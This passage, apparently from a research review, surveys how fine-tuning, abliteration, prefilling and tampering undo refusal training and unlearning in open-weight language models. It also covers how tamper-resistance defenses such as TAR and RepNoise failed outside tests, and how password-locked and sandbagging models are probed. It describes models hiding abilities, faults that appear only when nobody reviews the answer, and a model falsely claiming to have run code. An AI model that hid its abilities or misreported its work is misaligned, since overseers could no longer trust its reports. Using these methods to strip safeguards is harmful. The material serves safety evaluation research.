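If this explanation is right, training should take more fine-tuning to undo when it teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start. The probe-trained version is a counterexample. It scored only 0.07 when the attacker supplied the opening, so its safety extended well beyond the first words, yet it lost that safety after 75 steps of harmless fine-tuning. Depth may be necessary to make safety hard to remove by fine-tuning, but it was not sufficient here. Protecting the opening more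 strongly is not enough either. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an existing fine-tuning attack that bypasses defenses acting only on the first tokens.

### Refusal along one direction

Another explanation concerns the model's internal activity. At each point in the text, this activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared the average position for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones and called the difference the refusal direction. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), they found that removing this direction suppressed refusal in 13 chat models and adding it made models refuse. Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the weights, which takes a single GPU and no training on harmful answers.

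If refusal depends mostly on one direction, a small change to the weights should be enough to stop it, which would explain why a low-rank correction works so well. Refusal should then take more fine-tuning to undo if training spreads it over many directions or makes the model restore it when one direction is missing.

Guo and colleagues found a similar concentration in the weights. For each harmful request $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which shows how that log-probability responds to each weight. They averaged over $N$ requests to get a matrix called the empirical Fisher:

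$$\widehat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, $\delta^{\top}\widehat{F}\,\delta$ is approximately the mean squared change in that log-probability. The largest eigenvalue of $\widehat{F}$ gives the effect of the most damaging change of a given size. Before safety training, the most sensitive direction in each part of the model accounted for an average of 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After safety training and then fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer had grown 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science questions. Because the formula gives a squared change, the most damaging change of a given size would then move the log-probability of refusal about 3.3 times as far as before.

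The collapse may have caused that growth rather than resulted from it. The gradient of a log-probability tends to be larger when the answer is unlikely, and refusals had become unlikely by the second measurement. The same effect could explain why the eigenvalues shrank about a hundredfold during safety training, as refusals became more likely.

Removing the refusal direction raised the original Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but left the probe-trained version almost as safe as before. That version almost never refuses explicitly and instead tends to reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one or write garbled text, so the edit has little refusal behavior to remove. Yet 75 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data undid its safety training. Reliance on a single direction therefore helps explain why the direct edit takes so little effort, but a model without that weakness can still lose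 its safety training after a little fine-tuning.

Newer safety training did not consistently make the edit harder when Young compared five pairs of older and newer open models, allowing the same 100 search trials for each. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With a method that doesn't rely on a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only the increase in the OLMo pair under direction-based methods clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Young also notes that researchers disagree about whether refusal occupies one direction or several.

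### Drift back toward pretraining

The third explanation, which Ji and colleagues call elasticity, concerns the amount of training data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes it as the idea that pretraining data dominates what a model has learned, so fine-tuning quickly makes the model revert to its pretrained behavior. If the 100,000 safety examples for Llama 2 Chat averaged 200 tokens each, they came to 20 million tokens, while Llama 2's pretraining used about 2 trillion, or 100,000 times as many.

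If this account is right, safety training should take more fine-tuning to undo when there is much more of it, or when it starts during pretraining. The kind of fine-tuning data should matter less, which would explain why fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals.

The evidence is mixed. The original Llama model kept its refusals through 75 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, while the version with a small added correction lost its safety, as we would expect if the amount of safety training matters. But the second model returned to its state just before the probe training, an assistant with its refusals removed, rather than to its pretrained state, so the result shows only that a small, recent change was easy to lose. Qi and colleagues found that more passes through the Alpaca data did not steadily increase harmfulness, although they suspected that overtraining had made the answers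 worse.

In Guo and colleagues' models, the internal signal for refusal survived the harmless fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for compliance outweighed it. A few safety examples then restored refusals. A model that had reverted to its pretrained state would probably have needed more examples, though nobody has tested this by training a base model on the same ones.

Elasticity predicts that models trained on more safety examples should need more harmful fine-tuning before they comply. Yang and colleagues' eight models could have provided a direct test of this, because the developers of seven of them reported using between 70,000 and 200,000 safety examples, not counting the base models' own training. But after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, all of them answered at least 98% of requests, which is too close to the maximum to show a difference. Repeating the experiment with 5, 10 and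 20 harmful examples might show one.

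## Do defenses built against fine-tuning last?

Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples is enough to undo ordinary refusal training, so researchers have looked for training methods that make such attacks fail. These methods aim to increase tamper resistance, the degree to which a trained-in safeguard survives changes to a model's weights or internal activations. Few of these defenses still worked when outside researchers tested them, and those that did also made the model much less capable.

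Someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to be both harmful and capable, so a defense can try to prevent either one. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and found that twelve mainly try to make training on harmful examples ineffective, a strategy they call anchoring. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the harmful training succeed but causes that training to ruin the model's general ability.

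### Four ways to plan for an attack

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the answers in its training examples. For a model with weights $\theta$, let $L_h$ be the loss on harmful answers and $L_c$ the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker tries to lower $L_h$ without raising $L_c$. Ordinary safety training lowers $L_a = L_s + L_c$, where $L_s$ is the loss on refusals. The defenses modify $L_a$ to account for a future attack. Zloczower and colleagues group these modifications into four templates, each with a formula for the loss that the defender lowers.

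One template trains the model to stay safe under small disturbances:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_a(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a disturbance, $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the defender allows for, and $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary ability counts. Because of the maximum, training always works on the most damaging disturbance in the set. A defense called Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations at every layer instead of its weights. The protection covers only disturbances in $\Delta$. If training covers weight changes up to size 1, and each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction, the attack leaves the protected region after 100 steps.

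RepNoise, short for representation noising, tries to remove the information that an attack would build on:

$$L_a(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{noise}}(\theta)$$

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on harmful answers. $R_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the model's activations on a set of harmful examples are from random noise, so lowering it scrambles those activations. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each term. This template acts on the model's activations during the defender's training, but it can't stop later training from changing them.

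Other defenses rehearse the attack:

$$L_a(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$$

Here $\theta'$ is the weights after a simulated attack, and $R$ is high if the attack went well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known example, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, TAR simulates 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning, checks the model at points along the way, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have gone worse. It repeats this 750 times. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result 64 steps later would take too much computation, so TAR calculates the adjustment at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

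The choice of $R$ matters a great deal. Earlier methods, including Henderson and colleagues' blocking procedure, rewarded a high loss for the attacker. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps but stayed low in later ones. They therefore chose an $R$ that is lowest when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, and the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

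The remaining template ties harmful progress to general damage:

$$L_a(\theta) + K(\theta)$$

Here $K$ is the coupling term. In the self-destructive defense SEAM, it is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, $g_h$ for harmful answers and $g_c$ for ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_h$ changes the ordinary loss by about

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\; g_h \cdot g_c$$

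If the gradients point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the ordinary loss rises. The approximation holds only for small steps from the released weights. Both gradients change as the attacker trains, and nothing keeps them opposed after release.

All four templates require the defender to guess in advance what an attack will look like, but the attacker chooses the attack's length and method later, after getting the weights.

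### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defenses to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful answers at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. At each of 21 checkpoints over 3,375 steps, a judge model rated the usefulness of the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1. The researchers also ran the same attack on the undefended models.

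In all 72 defended runs, harmfulness was higher at the end of fine-tuning than at release, by 0.372 on average. That count alone is weak evidence against the defenses because it includes rises as small as 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528. The defenses also usually delayed the rise only briefly. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first of three passes through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

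The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. Ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

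In the Vaccine run, the attack made the model more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, a self-destructive defense, the attacked model lost some capability, but not enough to make it useless. VAA trains with perturbed weights and emphasizes the safety examples the model handles worst. On Qwen3, the attack left the VAA model with near-chance accuracy. Harmfulness in that run peaked at 0.363 before falling to 0.241, so an attacker might have done better by stopping early.

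VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, since harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model was much less capable than undefended Zephyr even before the attack, scoring 0.425 against 0.664, so a minimum useful ability of 0.5 would have ruled it out. It still scored above guessing, so the resistance may be real. The attack also stopped at 3,375 steps, so the result doesn't show whether longer training would break the defense.

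The experiment has other limits. Each run used a single random seed, and all runs used the same harmful dataset. The researchers adapted one of the six defenses from a different task, and they chose the settings for four of the defenses partly by using the same ability questions. They did not test TAR, SEAM, or any defense that removes harmful information.

### Searching for the best attack

An attacker can also try different methods and settings. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different settings for each pair of model and attack. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with weights released by the defenses' creators. For each pair, they kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10%.

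Worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for every model, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the defended versions, TAR lowered the worst case the most, by 0.12. But TAR cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

*TAMPERBENCH* runs forty trials of each of nine attacks, or 360 attempts per model. An attacker who had to run them all would spend far more effort than the most effective attempt takes on its own. The benchmark reports how harmful a model can become within this search, not how much effort that takes, so its scores aren't elicitation costs. They do show that an effective attack exists within a search that a small research group can run.

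Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. On two models, four of the defenses changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. The defenses CTRL and T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine) left the two Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.07 to 0.09, which is no better than guessing. Even so, average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

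Those last scores probably overstate the danger. The 10% limit compares each model with its own score before the attack, so an attack still counts as preserving a model's ability even if the model could barely answer a question to begin with. A fixed minimum score would have excluded both defenses as useless and their attacked versions as harmless.

### Why authors and outsiders get different numbers

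Papers that introduce defenses often report much more resistance to fine-tuning than other researchers find. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these papers often claim their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. To their knowledge, outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred fine-tuning steps.

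Part of this gap may come from comparing examples with steps. An attack with 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps at eight examples per step, but about 156 at 64 per step. A defense that withstands 10,000 examples may therefore be as strong as one that withstands several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps, which hides the difference in units.

Differences in units can't explain the case of TAR, which was originally claimed to resist up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise using the original released weights. They started with the original code and attack settings and changed one detail at a time.

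The smallest change was to repeat each attack with the training examples in a different random order. RepNoise's original test used a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. With five random orders, the most successful attacks at two of three learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR was tested on multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, where guessing scores 25% and the undefended model scores about 70%. TAR's original paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the other reached about 45%. With five random orders, the best run of each attack scored above 60%.

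An attacker who needs five attempts must use the compute for all five, so the original single-run results are still informative. But five runs of 1,000 steps take little compute, and the attacker can keep the best one. *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, had already described the method as very sensitive to choices such as the random seed. At the same learning rate, the defense held for three passes through the data with one seed and failed after one pass with another.

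Changing the learning-rate schedule made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues had found that TAR caused extremely large gradients in the first few steps, which seemed to disrupt the weights and ruin the model. A schedule that kept early training stable prevented this, and the attacker's loss then fell smoothly. The defense had therefore relied partly on a difficulty at the start of training, much like the one Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid when designing it. Switching to a widely used training program also made the attacks on both defenses more reliable.

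The choice of data also gave reason to doubt that the defenses had removed anything. Fine-tuning RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Fine-tuning TAR on text that the defense was meant to leave unaffected brought back most of its accuracy on the hazard questions. Unrelated text can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the model must still have had that knowledge. Even without fine-tuning, one early version of TAR scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in a chat format, though it scored at the guessing level in the standard test format.

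Averaging also made TAR look stronger, because the elicitation cost is that of the easiest successful attack, however many others fail. The TAR paper reported the mean result of 28 attacks, 20 of which were variants of fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which both teams found largely broke the defense.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced some of these problems to errors and corrected them. The chat-format weakness came from hazardous text accidentally included in the supposedly harmless training data. A bug in a software library had also overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples only in orders already used during TAR's training. After they fixed both errors, TAR consistently resisted 500 steps of nearly every attack they tried, but results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds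 of steps, which is close to what Casper and colleagues say outside testers have confirmed.

The corrected version still has a considerable effect within that limit. After 26 attacks, mostly of 500 steps, average accuracy on the biology questions was 35.2%, compared with 61% to 66% for the other methods in the same test. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores from 67.3% to 54.7%. It did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests to the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

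### Attacks that don't use fine-tuning

A defense that withstood all fine-tuning would not make a behavior harder to elicit if another attack took less effort than fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two attacks that need no gradients: abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from the weights, and prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. They trained their own versions of SEAM and TAR on Llama 3.1 8B and attacked them along with the original chat model.

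The table shows each attack's success rate on harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public collection. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, before any attack.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 20% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 47.4% |

SEAM offered little protection against abliteration. This makes sense because SEAM's coupling term makes gradient steps on harmful data damage the model, and abliteration takes no such steps. Removing a refusal direction lowered the SEAM model's general knowledge score by only 1.5 points, so it did not trigger the self-destruction.

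The abliteration figures come from trying 96 different edits to each model and counting a request as broken if any edit worked. An attacker who did this would have to generate up to 96 answers per request. When a single edit was chosen in advance using other requests, the attack still succeeded on 58% of requests to SEAM but only 6% of requests to TAR, barely more than with no attack. TAR therefore seems to make this attack harder too, although it had lost over 20 points of general knowledge. How much harder is uncertain, because the paper gives TAR's result on HarmBench requests over all 96 edits as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

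Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the attacks that a defense trains the model against. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered abliteration's success rate by 34 percentage points but did not protect against fine-tuning. Combining this defense with TAR helped against both, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests and abliteration on 67%. Training against an attack seems to protect mainly against that attack, so defenders must anticipate every kind.

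*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, similarly calls for wider testing. It argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to modify its weights, since they can manipulate prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

### What is a delay worth?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR increases the resources an attacker initially needs, but that attackers can eventually get around it. Qi and colleagues agree that such defenses may increase the resources needed in some cases, and compare them to burglary-resistant safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating helps buyers choose a safe even though they know it will eventually open.

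For an open-weight model, though, forcing an attacker to train for more steps adds little to the attack's cost. By the earlier illustrative estimate, the computation for the 3,375-step attack on an 8-billion-weight model costs about 90 cents. A defense that forced the attacker to train ten times longer would add about $8. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they say it is unclear whether finding training data is a serious obstacle.

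A defense that makes attacks unreliable may demand more skilled work from the attacker, because somebody has to diagnose the failed runs and find settings that work. Qi and colleagues needed that kind of skill to see why attacks on TAR were failing. This barrier may not last either. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that an attacker may have a model that can help with the engineering.

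Delaying an attack is more useful when something else also limits it. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned the defenses' settings to resist it. Booster, which penalizes progress after one simulated harmful step, then cut harmfulness on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defenses left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can limit the number of steps and screen the data, so the weaker attack may be closer to what its customers could do.

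Defenses can also reduce the accidental damage caused by fine-tuning on harmless text. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its economics score rose by 5 points while its accuracy on the biology questions rose by only 2. This protection is also incomplete, because Qi and colleagues recovered a lot of hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning on other harmless text.

Defenders could try to delay attackers longer by using more computation. TAR's resistance lasted longer as Tamirisa and colleagues increased the length of the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64. But 750 simulated attacks of 64 steps come to 48,000 steps, and the resulting model consistently resisted only about 500 steps of real attack. That is nearly 100 simulated steps for each step resisted. The developer and the attacker each have to do their training only once.

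Some newer methods have yet to face the outside tests described here. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, propose a defense that needs no additional training. They subtract the model's weights before safety training from those after it, find the strongest directions in the difference, and exaggerate them:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\, P_k\, \Delta W$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change that safety training made to a block of weights, and $P_k$ keeps only the part of that change along its $k$ strongest directions. In the main experiments, $k$ was 6 and $\alpha$ was 1.25, so the method multiplied the change along those six directions by 2.25. After fine-tuning on about 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded on 9% of requests to the treated Llama 2 model, compared with 63% for the untreated one. A different attack, which shifts the model's identity, succeeded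 on 42% of requests to the treated model, compared with 84% for the untreated one.

Those are large improvements for such a simple method, but the attack was small compared with the 9,000 examples that Zloczower and colleagues used. They classified LoX in their survey but did not test it, and Hossain and colleagues did not include it. Testing LoX with the same 3,375 steps, and with abliteration, would show whether it withstands these attacks or only delays them, as other defenses do.

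Perin and colleagues also found that more ordinary safety training helps protect a model, at least against accidental damage. They fine-tuned several versions of the Llama model on math problems. Attacks then succeeded on 33% of requests to the version trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% of requests to the one trained on 65,600. This fits the idea that more safety training takes longer to undo, but the math problems were harmless, and fine-tuning meant to remove safety training may not show the same difference.

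## When does a measured cost mislead?

The number of fine-tuning steps needed to bring a behavior back measures suppression only if the model already had the ability. If the model learned the ability from the fine-tuning examples, the number measures how hard it is to learn. Researchers often can't tell whether the ability was already there, because they don't know exactly what the model could do before the training that suppressed the behavior. Some have therefore built models with a known hidden ability.

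### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a model with 7 billion weights imitated the answers of one with 1 billion. The score with the password shows that the ability is present and is a ceiling for any attack that doesn't use the password.

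The researchers then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password. In programming, math and explaining mistakes in code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. These figures count distinct examples, not training steps, and training passed through the examples many times.

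The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, generated them, the locked model came to outperform Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own best performance, however many demonstrations were used. An evaluator with only those demonstrations could report a censored result at any budget, even for an ability that one good demonstration would have unlocked.

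Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to check the model's answers. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code critiques when the model being imitated was right often enough. In math, the imitated 1-billion-weight model was so poor that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward, and reinforcement learning did much worse. It failed completely when the locked model had learned to output random text. The cost of eliciting an ability through reinforcement learning therefore depends on how often the locked model answers correctly, as well as on what it can do with the password.

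Fine-tuning may hide an ability only superficially, so the researchers also trained small models with the lock from the start. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned the task first and the lock later, but still few.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) added circuit breaking to password-locked models to make the hidden ability harder to elicit. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), circuit breaking trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability with or without circuit breaking, while steering did not. In programming, only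 fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. An evaluator who prompted that model could therefore have measured a modest cost on multiple-choice questions but used up the budget without success in programming. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

Password-locked models are better for testing attacks than for estimating real elicitation costs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that they may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of goals that emerged in training or its reasoning about the situation. An attack that fails on a password-locked model is probably too weak to tell us much about any other model, but it may still fail on other models even if it succeeds on this one.

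### Counting trained parameters

The number of training steps is a crude way to tell eliciting from teaching, since one large update can change a model more than a hundred small ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) instead trains only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and measures how much this closes the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%.

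A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fitted the results across tasks and model families. Suppose that the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the parameter count $P$ and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. The share of the gap closed is then

$$r(P) = \frac{1}{1 + (100/P)^{0.64}}$$

This gives about 81% at 1,000 parameters, and reaching 99% would take about 130,000. As with prompt attempts, the cost depends heavily on the threshold.

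The study describes its method as "a potential route to distinguish elicitation from teaching". A small count suggests that the model already had most of the ability, because a hundred numbers can't store much new knowledge. But the count also depends on how the parameters are trained. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters of a 7-billion-weight model. The model's average score on six math tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning on word problems, so two evaluators using different training methods could report very different counts for the same ability. The gain on the word problems is unclear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76%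 in the text and 88.2% in a table. The score after training was 91% to 92%.

Donoway and colleagues propose counting information instead. Their measure, excess description length, is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^{*})$$

The first term is the sum of the model's prediction errors, in bits, on each training example just before it learns from that example. The second is the total error the finished model $\theta^*$ would make on $n$ new examples. The first term minus the second measures how much information the model absorbed from the data. With 100 examples, an average error of 3 bits during training and 1 bit afterwards, it absorbed 200 bits. If the training answers are random, the model can memorize them, but its predictions on new examples don't improve and the expected difference is zero.

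When training elicits an ability, Donoway and colleagues expect the bits absorbed per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows. When training teaches a new ability, the bits per example may rise at first, because the model has to assemble several pieces before any of them helps. They also preview an experiment in which teaching models a skill in advance, such as multiplication in a different notation, reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

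Their figures also give a reason to doubt that parameter counts alone can distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. Small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the training elicited an ability, but only above 1 bit per parameter when it taught one. Suppose eliciting one ability takes 200 bits at 0.02 bits per parameter, and teaching another takes 20,000 bits at 2 bits per parameter. Both would need 10,000 parameters, even though the second takes a hundred times as much information. Counting bits avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the learning rate and other training choices, and the theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

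### Comparing with something that was never there

Parameter limits are more useful when the same limit applies to a reference model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five pairs of 8-billion-parameter models. Only one model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as leaving out safety warnings, that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. Ten prompt attacks produced the faulty behavior at indistinguishable rates in models with and without the fault.

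The researchers then fine-tuned both models in each pair on obvious examples of the fault, but let training change only a random share of the parameters. When 5% of the parameters could change, the model with the hidden fault learned to show it everywhere faster than its partner in all five pairs. There was no such difference when the share was too small for either model to learn this, or large enough for both to learn it.

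Often there is no suitable reference model, so Kane and colleagues also compared different behaviors in one model. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters brought the false claims to 64% of the level reached by training the whole adapter, and the other two behaviors to 0%. This comparison is weaker because some behaviors are simply harder to learn. In one test, leaving tasks unfinished was hard to train into all five models, including the one that already had it as a hidden fault.

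Researchers can also test the model on facts that the attack data don't contain. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They fine-tuned each version for a single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers. For six of eight unlearning methods, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology rose by more than 25 percentage points. The step may have improved the models' general biology or their handling of the test format, but it can hardly have taught them that many hazardous facts.

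Absent facts are a weaker control for skills, because a model can learn a method from worked examples and apply it to new problems. For a more demanding control, Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model in both programming and math, then fine-tuned it on only one of them. Performance in the other also rose, which is hard to explain as teaching. But training on subjects that the lock had never covered recovered little, so an evaluator who sees no recovery from unrelated data can't conclude that the ability is gone.

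### Costs that look too high

Measured costs are probably inflated most often because the attack was weak. Che and colleagues ran nine fine-tuning attacks on a model protected by TAR, a defense that simulates attacks during training. Only one attack raised the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than 10 points. An evaluator who picked three of the nine at random would have had a two-in-three chance of missing that attack and reporting a censored result.

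Reusing an attack developed on the undefended model can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, notes that durability tests mislead unless the attacker derives the attack again on the defended model. Abliteration, for example, removes the direction that carries refusal, but defensive training may have moved that direction. Removing the old one would then have little effect, even if the defense were weak.

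A model that refuses everything also appears to resist attack, as the version trained with representation bending did in Chua and colleagues' comparison. Evaluators can catch this by asking the model harmless questions on the same subjects throughout the attack. If it refuses those too, evaluators can learn little from the result about how deeply the training suppressed the harmful behavior in particular.

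Damage to the model is harder to spot, since a damaged model may still answer multiple-choice questions. The table gives Che and colleagues' results for some of their unlearned models. The first three numeric columns show accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and the last column shows the quality of long answers, rated from 0 to 1. Tampering means changing the model's weights or internal activity.

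| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM (imitates ignorance) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU (scrambles activity) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

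TAR resisted tampering far better than the others, but it could barely write a coherent answer. Che and colleagues account for this with a score that subtracts the general ability lost from the hazardous knowledge lost:

$$U = \frac{(W - W') - (G - G')}{W - W_{\text{guess}}}$$

$W$ and $G$ are the original model's scores on hazardous biology and general ability, and $W'$ and $G'$ are the scores after unlearning. TAR lowered the hazardous biology score by 0.42 and the general ability score by 0.38, so its unlearning score is 0.09, compared with 0.96 for circuit breaking. But damage alone didn't make the knowledge hard to recover. The gradient difference method left the model's answers about as poor as TAR did, and tampering still restored nearly all of the model's accuracy.

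Some damage is confined to nearby subjects, where a general test would miss it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for it in the model's weights. They use the diagonal of a Fisher matrix like the one in Guo and colleagues' study of refusals, which gives one value per weight for how strongly it affects the model's predictions on a set of texts. If $F$ is the list of these values before unlearning and $F'$ the list afterwards, the relative change on texts $C$ is

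$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C) - F'(C) \rVert}{\lVert F(C) \rVert} \times 100\%$$

TRIAGE calculates the change for the texts to forget, for related texts that the model should still know, and for general text. It classifies an unlearning run as having no effect if all three changes are below 1.5%. A run is globally destructive if the change for general text is at least 75% of the larger of the other two changes. Otherwise, the class depends on whether the change is larger for the texts to forget than for the related texts.

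The researchers tested 12 methods on up to four models and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could fall into different classes. On Llama 3.1 8B, three methods barely changed the Fisher values. RMU changed them by 7.05% for the hazardous texts, 6.04% for related science and 0.24% for general text. The modified model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous texts and 100-fold on the related ones, but stayed the same on general text. An attack on such a model would have to repair some ordinary science along with the hazardous knowledge, and a general test would not reveal this.

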